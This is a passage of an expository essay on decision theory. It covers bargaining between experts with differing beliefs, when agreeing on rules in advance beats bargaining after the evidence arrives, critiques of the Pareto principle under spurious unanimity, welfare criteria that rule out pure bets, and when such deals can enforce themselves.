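This applies to both procedures, but the weights respond to evidence differently in each. In the ex ante bargain, Carol and Dan expect the same gain, so the planner starts with equal weights and a 50% belief that the disease is bacterial. After the test, the planner updates that belief to 70%. This is equivalent to multiplying each doctor's weight by the probability that doctor gave the result. Carol thought a bacterial result 62% likely (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and Dan thought it 38% likely, so her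 updated opinion now has a weight of 0.62 and his has 0.38. The weights shift here too, but because the doctors share the same goals, the shift can be described as one person learning from evidence.

The doctors' predictions do not affect interim bargaining. After the bacterial result, Carol is 90% sure that the disease is bacterial and Dan is 37% sure. They settle on a combination that leans toward the antibacterial drug, so Carol expects to gain 0.81 from the bargain and Dan only 0.65. Because Dan expects to gain less, his opinion gets a weight of 0.55 and Carol's gets 0.45. The evidence has therefore moved weight toward the doctor who predicted it less well.

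Carol and Dan compromise on a 61% belief that the disease is bacterial, and after a viral result they would compromise on a 61% belief that it is viral. So they treat a test they both know to be 70% accurate as if it were 61% accurate.

### The general results and their conditions

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo prove that this underreaction occurs in a broader class of problems. They assume two possible states of the world, at least two experts who disagree, and signals that carry some information. They also assume that the set of achievable payoffs is strictly convex with a smooth boundary, as the quarter circle of drug combinations is. There is then a threshold for the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal in one state divided by its probability in the other. When a signal's ratio is above the threshold, the ex ante rule does better than interim bargaining in the state that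 the signal supports, and when it is below, the rule does better in the other state. Interim bargaining responds to the evidence, but less than the ex ante rule does.

Under the same assumptions, interim bargaining is always inadmissible. The proof uses the complete class theorem, a standard result in statistics, by which any admissible rule is the best rule for some single prior. Bayes' rule requires the odds after a signal to equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and no single prior meets this requirement for both of the doctors' choices. A bacterial result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. After it, the doctors act on odds of about 1.54 to 1 in favour of a bacterial cause, which would require prior odds of 0.66 to 1. After a viral result they act on the reverse odds, which would require prior odds of 1.51 to 1.

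The result or its proof relies on each assumption. If the experts agree, interim bargaining is ordinary Bayesian choice and wastes nothing. If a signal settles the question, they agree once they have seen it, unless one of them had ruled the truth out. Smoothness matters because at a corner of the feasible set the planner's belief can change without changing the treatment, and then the faulty weights may do no harm. The restriction to two states lets the proof rank every signal by how strongly it supports one of them. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo suspect, but have not proved, that underreaction and inadmissibility also hold with more states, if the signals have enough order, and when experts have different utilities. With different utilities, the bargain no longer corresponds to a planner with one averaged belief, so the method of proof fails.

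A weaker result holds for any number of states, but only for two experts. If the experts disagree enough about which signals they will see, interim bargaining is Pareto-inefficient as judged by their own priors. The result again requires a strictly convex set of payoffs with a smooth frontier. The experts must also still disagree after every signal, and each must gain something from every undominated treatment that both would accept.

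The proof relies on a trade between signals. Starting from the interim bargains, Carol and Dan could agree to lean further toward the antibacterial drug after a bacterial result and further toward the antiviral one after a viral result. If they adopt the ex ante rule in full, Dan expects to lose 0.065 when the result is bacterial, which he thinks is 38% likely, and to gain 0.058 when it is viral, which he thinks is 62% likely. His expected net gain is about 0.011, and so is Carol's.

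Such a trade remains unless the planner's relative weights vary in proportion to how well each expert predicted the signal. Interim weights depend on expected gains, and the assumptions keep those gains away from zero, so the ratio between the weights cannot become very large or very small. But the ratio of the probabilities the experts gave to a signal has no such limit, so if it varies widely enough across signals, the weights cannot vary in proportion to it.

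The experts have nothing to trade except the decision itself. A treatment is a public good for them, and neither can pay the other to give way. Betting on the evidence helps because each side can concede where it thinks doing so is unlikely to matter.

### When either side can veto a change

The doctors in the example lost little because they could always find a combination that both liked. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo use the term "hard choices" for cases in which the doctors may not find one. In these cases, the right treatment gains α, the wrong one loses a larger amount β, and doing nothing gives zero.

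Suppose now that each drug works only when given alone. The right drug gains 1 and the wrong one loses 2, so a doctor will accept the antibacterial drug only if she or he puts the probability of a bacterial cause above two thirds. Before any test, Carol expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from the antibacterial drug and Dan expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4. For the antiviral drug, these values are swapped. Both doctors expect drawing lots between the drugs to do harm on average, so without evidence they do nothing.

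The doctors then order a series of independent tests, each 70% accurate. An ex ante bargain gives their opinions equal weight at the start, so the planner begins at even odds. The planner uses the antibacterial drug when the likelihood ratio for a bacterial cause is above β/α = 2, the antiviral drug when it is below one half, and otherwise does nothing.

In interim bargaining, Dan has to be convinced too. He started at odds of 4 to 1 against a bacterial cause, so the evidence has to overcome those odds as well as the risk of harm. He agrees to the antibacterial drug only if the likelihood ratio is above

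(β/α) × *p*/(1 − *p*) = 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8,

where *p* is each doctor's confidence in their own theory. Carol applies the same standard to the antiviral drug.

Each bacterial result multiplies the likelihood ratio by 2.33, and each viral result divides it by the same amount. With five tests, a three-to-two majority gives a ratio of 2.33, which is enough for the ex ante rule but far below the 8 that interim bargainers require. A four-to-one majority gives 12.7, which is enough for both. Under the ex ante rule, the parties therefore always follow the majority. They choose the right drug with probability 0.837 and the wrong one with probability 0.163, for an expected payoff of 0.837 − 2 × 0.163 = 0.51. Interim bargainers act only on a majority of four or five. They choose the right drug with probability 0.528 and the wrong one with probability 0.031, for an expected payoff of 0.47.

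| Number of tests | Expected payoff, rule agreed beforehand | Expected payoff, bargaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

These payoffs are the same whether the disease is bacterial or viral, so they hold under any prior. The general theorem on inadmissibility does not cover this case, because the feasible payoffs form a triangle rather than a smooth curve, but the table shows directly that the interim procedure is inadmissible.

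The interim payoff falls when the doctors add a fourth test. After three bacterial results the likelihood ratio is 12.7 and Dan agrees to act, but a viral result on the fourth test lowers it to 5.4 and he withdraws his consent. Both doctors would therefore vote at the outset to stop at three tests, even if the fourth were free. A lone decision maker never has this reason to avoid evidence, because they can ignore a useless result. Under the ex ante rule, each additional test in the table raises the payoff.

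The ex ante rule needs enforcement exactly where the two procedures differ. After three bacterial results and two viral ones, Dan thinks a bacterial cause is only 37% likely and expects the antibacterial drug to do harm, with a payoff of −0.89. He expects the antiviral drug to do slight harm too, so he prefers to do nothing. Because the status quo is the default, he can get that outcome by refusing to agree. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo connect this with institutions such as legislatures, which keep the old law until they pass a new one, and regulators, which require new drugs to outperform existing ones.

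More confident doctors lose more. If each is 90% sure of their own theory, the interim threshold rises to 18, so with five tests they act only on a unanimous result, and their expected payoff drops to 0.16. At 99% the threshold is 198, so they do nothing even after five identical results, which have a likelihood ratio of 69. As long as both have some doubt, they will act after enough tests, and the loss shrinks toward zero as the number of tests grows. If both are dogmatic, meaning completely certain, the threshold is infinite and they never leave the status quo.

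The ex ante rule is the same for all these doctors because their opposing priors always average to even odds. As the number of tests grows, the rule's payoff approaches 1, the payoff from knowing the cause. Dogmatic doctors would gladly agree to the rule, since each is certain that most of the tests will support their own view. But if most of the tests support the other view, the losing doctor has to allow a treatment they are still certain will do harm. The group gains most from the deal when the doctors are dogmatic, which is also when they are least able to believe afterwards that they should honour it.

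### Timing when the parties share their probabilities

Parties can lose by bargaining late even when their priors don't differ. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) gives the example of a laptop maker and a chip supplier who will share the profit from a new machine. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the maker knows the same about the other components. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other's hardware will be new. The profit is $12 million with old components, $9 million with new components and an old chip, and $15 million if both are new. The maker is risk-neutral, while the supplier is risk-averse and its utility is the square root of the money it receives.

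If the maker and supplier apply the Nash solution after they learn the profit, the supplier gets a third of it. A supplier with an old chip then receives $4 million or $3 million, depending on the maker's components. The maker could instead pay a flat $3.5 million at the same expected cost, and the supplier would prefer that. The waste is small here because the supplier values removing the risk at about $18,000. But de Clippel and colleagues show that if the sets of feasible payoffs are smooth, a contract that applies the Nash solution separately in each state is almost always inefficient at the time of signing.

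The loss is larger when big opportunities come to one party at a time. Suppose Erin and Frank will play one of two games, each equally likely. In both games they can take a payoff of 2 each. In the first, Erin can instead take 9 and leave Frank with nothing, and in the second, Frank can take 9 and leave Erin with nothing. If they wait to learn which game it is and then apply the Nash solution, the player who can take the 9 gets it with a probability of about 36%, and otherwise they take 2 each. Averaged over the two games, each expects about 2.9. If they had agreed beforehand that whoever could take the 9 would have it, each would have expected 4.5.

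They can get this by fixing one exchange rate μ between their utilities before they know the game, then choosing the outcome that maximizes *U*₁ + μ*U*₂ in whichever game comes up. This is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum again, with μ as the ratio of the two weights.

Fixing the exchange rate means giving up on making each game fair on its own. Frank gets nothing in a game that favours Erin, and his compensation is that the other game might have come up. They still have to bargain over the rate μ, and they can use a fairness rule such as the Nash solution to choose it. If they play several games in a row, the prizes must be independent of one another. If one game is for a printer and the next is for the ink, the winner of the printer will value the ink more, so the sum for each game no longer measures the value of the whole series.

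Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows that essentially only utilitarian rules, which maximise a weighted sum of utilities, make timing irrelevant. A rule that picks one outcome from every set of feasible payoffs is linear if settling a problem before an uncertainty resolves gives everyone the same expected payoff as waiting to settle whichever case arises. Myerson proves that a linear rule that always picks efficient outcomes must be utilitarian.

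A weaker condition, concavity, requires only that settling early never makes anyone worse off than waiting. Myerson combines it with efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options nobody chose does not change the choice. Only utilitarian rules and egalitarian rules, which equalise the parties' gains on some scale, satisfy all three conditions.

Under the Nash solution, the parties may disagree about when to bargain. Suppose Erin and Frank's options depend on the toss of a fair coin. If it lands heads, they can divide £100. If it lands tails, they can sign a contract that brings Erin £50 and Frank £10, with no payments between them. Both value money pound for pound, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If they bargain after the toss, they split the £100 evenly or sign the contract, so Erin expects £50 and Frank £30. If they bargain before the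 toss, each expects £40, because Frank gets £70 of the £100 on heads to make up for his smaller share of the contract on tails. The expected total is £80 either way, but Erin will want to bargain after the toss and Frank before it.

The Nash solution can be less sensitive to timing when the parties know what they can share and are unsure only about what happens if talks fail. If they are dividing a fixed sum of money, and each values every extra pound the same, each gets their disagreement payoff plus half of what remains after both disagreement payoffs are subtracted. The average of that division over several possible disagreement points is the same as the division at the average point, so it makes no difference when they bargain. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, studies this kind of uncertainty and finds that the Nash and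 egalitarian solutions both belong to a wider family of linear rules.

A fixed exchange rate works for Erin and Frank because they agree on the odds of each game. If they disagreed, the rate would have to change with the game that came up, as the weights do for Alice and Bob. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), this is a general weakness of Harsanyi's theorems in support of utilitarianism, which do not extend well from lotteries with given probabilities to the standard framework in economics, where each person has their own probabilities. When beliefs differ, respecting a group's unanimous preferences before the uncertainty resolves can conflict with judging the results afterwards.

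### One decision at a time

Parties can also bargain too narrowly even if no evidence arrives between decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, show this with the example of Jenny, who gives each of two moral theories a 50% chance of being right and resolves the conflict as if the theories were bargaining. She has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving a fixed sum of money to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to homeless people. One theory, which is utilitarian, slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours spending the money on extinction risk. The other, which is closer to common sense, strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

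| Jenny's two choices | Value by the utilitarian theory | Value by the common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she bargains over each choice separately, with each theory's worst outcome as its disagreement point, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin both times. This is because the theories have equal weight and rank the two options in each choice in opposite ways. Two coin tosses make the four rows equally likely, which is worth zero on average to each theory. If she bargains over both choices together, each theory can get its preferred option in the choice where it has more at stake. The Nash solution is then to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each theory.

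Carol and Dan could have made the same kind of trade between test results. Each would have given way after the results they thought less likely, just as each moral theory gives way where less is at stake for it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the example against the Nash solution as a guide to moral uncertainty. Nobody can put every future decision into one negotiation, and there is no natural way to divide a life into smaller negotiations, so a method whose recommendations depend on the division gives arbitrary results. Jenny could avoid the problem by putting both theories on one scale of value and maximising the expected total, as long as the value of each choice under each theory does not depend on the other choice. This again uses a fixed exchange rate, and it requires a way to compare units of value between the theories, which the Nash solution does not need.

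## Whether the gains from betting on disagreement are real

Under their starting priors, Alice and Bob each expect to lose 7 if the cake deal is reopened. But if Alice is right that red has a 90% chance, Bob's expected value from the bet is only 3, and if Bob is right, Alice's is only 3. The bet also lowers the total value to 30, whatever the colour, from the 40 that an even split would produce. Both sides want the deal only because at least one of them is mistaken, so an outsider may doubt that it should be protected from reopening.

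### Agreement for opposite reasons

According to the Pareto principle, a policymaker or moral observer should prefer one option to another if everyone affected does. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) objects that the principle ignores why people agree. He calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the old way of life gone, and they expect the bridge to sweep it away by bringing in foreign goods and techniques. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and they expect the bridge to leave it intact and add only a little convenience. Everyone therefore favours the bridge, and an international organisation is eager to build it. Mongin argues that the organisation should not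 treat this agreement as a case for building.

The cake bet has the same structure. In its mirror image, Alice gets the cake if it is green and Bob gets it if it is red. Both prefer the original, by 27 to 3, Alice because she thinks red is more likely and wants the cake herself, and Bob because he thinks green is more likely and wants it himself. An observer who knows only their preferences and reasons cannot adopt both sets of reasons at once. Mongin concludes that such an agreement gives the observer no reason to favour or oppose the deal.

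Mongin assumes that everyone is rational in the sense of obeying Leonard Savage's axioms, so each person acts on a single probability function and a single utility function. Even then, spurious agreement is very common. If two people's priors differ at all, there is some event that one thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. If they also rank two outcomes in opposite ways, there is always a bet that both want.

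### What an impartial planner can respect

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993; journal version 1995), Mongin had already shown that the Pareto principle conflicts with Savage's axioms when people differ in both beliefs and tastes. Suppose a planner obeys the axioms and adopts every strict preference that all the individuals share. If their beliefs and tastes are diverse enough, the planner must also adopt one individual's probabilities or one individual's utilities, which Mongin calls a form of dictatorship. A stronger version of the principle also requires the planner to side with anyone who has a strict preference when nobody else objects. Under similar conditions, no planner who obeys the axioms can satisfy it.

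The cake shows where the trouble starts. Let a planner give red a probability *q*, and let *a* be the value the planner places on Alice getting the cake and *b* the value of Bob getting it. The planner prefers the bet to its mirror image only if

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* > (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*, which simplifies to (2*q* − 1)(*a* − *b*) > 0.

So the planner must either think red is more likely and favour Alice, or think green is more likely and favour Bob. A planner who cares equally about Alice and Bob is indifferent between the bets, although both owners strictly prefer the same one.

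This result does not apply to the robot with shifting weights, because the robot breaks Savage's axiom that the ranking of outcomes does not depend on the state of the world. It prefers to feed Alice if the cake is red and Bob if it is green, which lets it respect every agreement between its owners, including the spurious ones.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, keep the axioms and narrow the Pareto principle instead. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each man's payoff is 1 if he wins, 0 if they don't fight, and −5 if he loses and dies. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so he expects at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 and prefers to fight. Yet the payoffs add up to −4 whoever wins. They argue that society cannot use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, though they do not argue that the duel should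 not take place.

Their restricted condition applies only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If every individual is indifferent between two such options, the planner must be too. They prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when the planner's probabilities are a linear combination of the individuals' probabilities, and likewise for utilities. With equal weights, a planner for Alice and Bob gives red a 50% chance and cuts the cake in half.

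Averaging can itself lead to dynamic inconsistency. Suppose the two doctors, Carol and Dan, initially put the probability that the disease is bacterial at 80% and 20%, which average to 50%. A test that is right 70% of the time then gives a bacterial result. A planner who updates the average gets 70%, but one who averages the doctors' updated opinions, 90% and 37%, gets 64%. A committee that averages its members' opinions again after every result will therefore depart from its own plan even if nobody bargains. Taking the geometric mean of the doctors' odds avoids this, because it gives 70% whether the planner combines their opinions before or after updating.

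Private information causes another difficulty, because an observer may be right to reject a probability judgement that everyone shares. Mongin imagines two people who each privately draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls, and then put it back. Both report that the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd than even. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer who hears both reports knows that the total is two, which is even. If the two people hear each other's reports, they reach the same conclusion and the difficulty disappears. It does not arise for Alice and Bob, who already know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them.

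### Two tests for a gain

Averaging gives a planner a complete ranking of options. Economists have also proposed narrower tests, which check only whether a particular deal counts as an improvement.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* sets two conditions for a deal *f* to dominate an alternative *g*. Everyone affected, meaning everyone who is not indifferent between *f* and *g* in every state, must strictly prefer *f* by their own beliefs. There must also be a single probability distribution *p*₀ under which all of them would gain:

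E[*u*ᵢ(*f*)] > E[*u*ᵢ(*g*)] for every affected person *i*, with every expectation taken under *p*₀.

Nobody has to hold the belief *p*₀, and it does not have to lie between the parties' beliefs, because when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong and all of them may be. An outsider who knows the parties' utility functions can check this second condition without knowing what anyone believes.

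Some deals between people who disagree would still appeal to both if they agreed. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose an initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks success is 90% likely but will not risk her own money. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, thinks it is only 30% likely. He puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would also want the deal if Barry shared Agnes's belief.

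A pure bet replaces sure amounts of money with uncertain ones without adding to the total. It can never pass the test if everyone is risk-neutral or risk-averse. To gain under *p*₀, each person would have to expect more money than the sure amount they gave up. The expected amounts would then add up to more than the total, which is impossible. This rules out the deal in which Alice and Bob divide a fixed sum according to a hundred signals, if the alternative is an even split.

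Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, start from a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson over what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure that the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure that it was artificial. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, so they agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100 and the winner would spend $50 on a new pillow. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the replacement.

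Their belief-neutral criterion judges everyone by the same belief and repeats the judgement for every "reasonable" belief, by which they mean every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. It comes in two versions:

- With fixed welfare weights, one option is belief-neutral superior to another if its weighted sum of expected utilities is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one.
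- Without fixed weights, an option is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from one belief to the next. An option is belief-neutral efficient if no reasonable belief has such an alternative.

Many options fall into neither class. Suppose Wilson had instead been 90% sure that the pillow was poisonous, and that removing a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public. The bet's total would then be positive by Wilson's belief and negative by Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend leaving people alone in such cases.

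### The cake bet and the doctors' rule

If the chance of red is *q*, Alice expects 30*q* from the cake bet and Bob expects 30(1 − *q*). No value of *q* gives both of them at least 20, so the bet fails the no-betting test.

The bet also does badly by the belief-neutral criterion. With equal weights, the total is 30 for the bet and 40 for an even split, whatever the belief. The bet is inefficient even if the weights aren't fixed. Under Alice's belief, it is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. A lottery that gives her an 80% chance of the whole cake, and otherwise splits it evenly, is worth 28 to her and 4 to him. Under every other belief between Alice's and Bob's, a similar lottery is better for both of them than the bet.

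By contrast, both doctors gain from the "hard choices" rule whatever their beliefs. They agree before five tests to follow the majority of the results, and this has a higher expected payoff than bargaining after the tests, whether the disease is bacterial or viral.

| Deal and alternative | Is there one belief under which both gain? | Change in the total, by the beliefs between the two parties' |
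|---|---|---|
| Cake bet instead of an even split | No | A loss under all of them |
| Agnes's company instead of no company | Yes | A gain under all of them |
| Pillow bet instead of no bet | No | A loss under all of them |
| Pillow bet with possible poison instead of no bet | No | A loss under some, a gain under others |
| Doctors' rule instead of late bargaining | Yes | A gain under all of them |

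Like the doctors' deal, any deal that two parties with the same utility function both prefer by their own priors passes the no-betting test. Carol's belief can serve as *p*₀, because Dan shares her utility function and would also prefer the deal if he judged by her belief. The deal is also belief-neutral superior, because its expected gain under any weighted average of their beliefs is the same weighted average of the gains they each expect, and both of those are positive. Gilboa and colleagues likewise find unanimity convincing when people have the same tastes, and this follows from their averaging theorem.

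So it matters what the parties bet with. Alice and Bob bet with the cake, so whatever one wins, the other loses. Carol and Dan bet with influence over a decision whose results they share, so if the evidence leads them to a better treatment, both doctors gain equally, whoever won the argument.

Many real deals do both, as when business partners who disagree about a product have to decide whether to launch it and how to divide the profit. Such a deal passes the no-betting test if, under some shared belief, the better decision is worth enough to make up for the transfer. The cake bet would pass if a whole cake were worth 50 to each owner instead of 30, since each would then expect 25 at even odds. But tossing a coin for the cake would also be worth 25 to each, so they could gain as much without disagreeing.

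The no-betting test has a weakness that the belief-neutral criterion avoids. Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and can put them into a joint project. It returns 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in one state, nothing to Abigail and 3 to Bart in a second, and 4 to each in a third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart of the second. The project passes the test because each would expect about 2.33 if the three states were equally likely, even though both are sure that the third will not occur. Anyone could therefore make a bet pass by adding a far-fetched state in which everybody wins. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* acknowledges that the choice of states requires care.

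Failing these tests does not by itself mean that the loser may reopen a deal. Before anyone looks at the cake, an even split does not rank above the bet under the no-betting test, because both owners prefer the bet. Once they see that the cake is red, they no longer disagree about its colour, and giving it all to Alice and cutting it in half are both Pareto-efficient. A planner who adds up utilities would still want to halve it, because the total would be 40 instead of 30, but would also halve a cake that Alice had owned all along.

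### Whether outsiders should overrule the parties

The simplest reply to the objection is that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs. If two adults know that they disagree and still want to bet, an outsider who stops them is overriding their judgement. Morris's argument that probabilities are no less personal than utilities supports this reply. One person may value an apple at twice a banana while another does the reverse, or one may think a high oil price twice as likely as a low one while another thinks the reverse. The equations are the same in both cases, and trade makes each person better off by their own standards.

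*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* replies that differences in belief are unlike differences in taste. A trader who was certain about the oil price can turn out to be wrong, whereas a taste for apples cannot be mistaken. People also ask experts for probabilities, but not for which fruit to like. This shows that beliefs are open to criticism in a way that tastes are not, but it doesn't show that an outsider's belief is better than the parties'.

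The reply from personal judgement is weakest when someone else bears the bettor's losses. A pension fund that earned half the market's return could hardly defend itself by saying that it had adopted an optimistic belief on its members' behalf.

Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion is paternalistic, and they limit it to cases where the planner knows that some beliefs are distorted. They mean people who misread evidence, for example through overconfidence, and they explicitly set aside differences in priors. Applying the criterion to Alice and Bob, who both update correctly, therefore requires a further argument that one of them has made an error and not merely started with a different prior.

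Mongin also limits his objection. He separates what people prefer from what they decide, and treats the legitimacy of democratic decisions as a different matter from the Pareto principle. The same distinction could apply to contracts. Alice's claim to the red cake may rest on Bob's consent, even if an observer has no reason to think the bet was a good idea.

Mongin's argument may also reach too far. He extends it to cases without uncertainty, in which everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both groups accept the two together. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. By that standard, many ordinary political compromises would be spurious, which is a reason to prefer tests that rule out agreements only when they rest on conflicting beliefs.

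Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo defend betting on different grounds. They accept that speculation can be harmful when people trade private goods, especially in financial markets, but argue that in a collective decision it "may be essential to improving welfare". An agreement made in advance uses the evidence to determine impartially whose theory should count for more, and each expert expects the evidence to favour their own. The tests support this defence for experts with shared goals, but it does not apply to the cake.

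### The case for limiting bets

If some bets bring no real gain, preventing them may do good. Economists usually favour complete markets, in which people can trade on every contingency, because they are Pareto-efficient. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, argue that this defence is weaker when people trade because their beliefs differ. They propose a welfare criterion for ranking market structures and describe circumstances in which markets with borrowing limits or transaction costs rank higher. The version Blume and colleagues published in 2018 also explores the social benefits of leaving some markets out.

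*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* describes a criterion that scores an outcome by the lowest expected utility anyone has under the least favourable belief in a set of possible beliefs. If that set runs from Bob's belief to Alice's, the cake bet scores 3 and an even split scores 20. Such a criterion gives great weight to what happens to the worse predictor, who can end up with almost nothing in a complete market.

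Limits on betting also have drawbacks. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that speculation can give traders a reason to pay for information that also helps others insure themselves. Without disagreement, too few would pay, because everyone else can learn part of that information from market prices. Overoptimistic buyers can also keep a market going when fear of hidden defects would otherwise shut it down. In such cases, the criterion can count a bet as beneficial even though the bettors' beliefs are distorted.

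A regulator could apply the no-betting test to large financial deals by asking the parties for one belief under which none of them loses. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* suggests that the regulator would fix the range of acceptable utility functions in advance and require a pension fund to be more cautious than a hedge fund. The parties would not have to reveal their actual beliefs.

Later work has questioned whether each person's uncertainty can be captured by a single probability function. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the test may be too narrow for people who are not Bayesian and cannot settle on precise probabilities. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on the belief-neutral criterion and studies how a planner should choose a belief when individuals' models of the world conflict and any of them may be misspecified.

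## What enforcement can hold, and what it costs

The rule Carol and Dan agreed on for reading their tests benefits both doctors, but Dan will want to break it when a narrow majority of the results goes against him. A court with power over both could hold him to it. Without such a court, a party stays in a deal only while leaving would be worse for it, and economists have worked out which deals can survive under that condition.

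### Deals that enforce themselves

A deal is self-enforcing if, after every possible history, each party expects to do at least as well by continuing as by walking away, given its beliefs at that point. This has to hold after every history because if a party would leave after one of them, the others cannot count on anything it promised to do later.

In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (1988), the economists Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall studied a risk-neutral firm that shares risk with a risk-averse worker when neither can commit. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studies two people who receive a total income of 1 in every period. Chance decides how much of it each of them gets, and both can see the result. Whoever gets more may hand some over, but nobody can force them to. The harshest credible threat is never to share again, so an arrangement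 enforces itself if, for both people and in every period,

*u*(*c*) + β*V* ≥ *u*(*y*) + β*V*₀.

Here *y* is the person's income this period, *c* is what they consume under the arrangement, and β is the discount factor. *V* is the expected value of the arrangement from the next period on, and *V*₀ is the value of living on their own income forever.

In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each person is equally likely to receive everything or nothing, utility is the square root of consumption, and the discount factor β is 0.5. Equal sharing would be worth 1.41 to the person who has just received everything, but keeping it all and then living alone is worth 1.5, so equal sharing fails. The two can still share less, because if whoever receives everything always hands over 36%, continuing is worth exactly 1.5 to that person. Equal sharing also holds if β is 0.59 or more.

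Patience can therefore replace much of a court's enforcement. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) shows that sufficiently patient people share risk fully in the long run, while less patient people never do. But for any discount factor below one, some efficient deals are so lopsided that one person gains almost nothing on average and will leave when their income is high.

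The theory may explain how people insure each other without written contracts. In village economies, a household's consumption moves with its own income, which would not happen if villagers fully pooled their risks. In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall attribute this to the households' inability to commit.

### A new cake every round

People who share risk keep to their bargain because they may need help later, but people who bet against each other can keep to theirs because each expects to win the later bets. Suppose Alice and Bob receive a new cake every round. Alice is always 90% sure the next one is red, Bob is always 90% sure it is green, and neither learns from the results. As before, Alice gets a red cake and Bob a green one. The loser can renege by seizing half the cake, which is worth 20, but then the two will split every later cake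 equally.

Suppose the first cake is red. Let δ be the discount factor from one round to the next. If Bob complies, he gets nothing now and expects 27 in every later round, which is worth 27δ/(1 − δ) in total. If he reneges, he gets 20 now and 20 in every later round. Complying pays if

27δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 20δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 20/27, or about 0.74.

If each is *p* sure of winning, the threshold is 2/(3*p*).

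| Each party's confidence of winning | Expected gain from a bet over an even split | Lowest discount factor at which the loser complies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 7 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.83 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.95 |

The discount factor also covers the risk that the relationship ends. If Alice and Bob do not mind waiting but each cake has a 26% chance of being their last, δ is 0.74, so even confident bettors need to expect a fairly long future together.

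Strong disagreement makes the bet easier to enforce because each side expects to lose more if the betting stops. The threat of ending it deters Bob only because he is sure that he is about to start winning. An outsider who thinks red and green are equally likely would prefer even splits to bets, and so would expect the punishment to make both sides better off.

Alice may also not want to carry out the threat. After Bob reneges, both still expect 27 from a bet and 20 from an even split, so both would rather forget the breach and bet again. If Bob expects this, the threat does not deter him. Bold's *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* raises a related objection to theories of risk sharing in larger groups, which assume that a whole group can coordinate on an arrangement but that members who break away together cannot. A shorter punishment wastes less. If δ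 is 0.9, Bob expects to lose 21.7 from four rounds of even splits, more than the 20 he could seize. But he and Alice would still both prefer to cut those four rounds short.

### How far the weights can move

By their own priors, Alice and Bob can do better than betting separately on each cake. Under the weight-shifting theorem, an efficient deal must track the colours across rounds. Every red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and every green cake divides it by nine. If they start with equal weights, the whole cake should go to whoever's colour has come up more often so far, and they should halve it if the counts are equal. Over two rounds, each expects 54.9 from this deal, against 54 from separate bets. Over unlimited rounds, with δ at 0.9, each expects 294 from this deal, 270 from separate bets and 200 from even splits.

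Keeping score is harder to enforce because a party who has fallen behind gets nothing until the score is level again. With δ still at 0.9, Bob estimates that the deal is worth 250 to him when he is one behind, 220 when two behind and 193 when three behind. Reneging is always worth 200, so he leaves when he falls three behind. Alice and Bob would each sign this deal expecting the other to fall three behind and leave after about four rounds.

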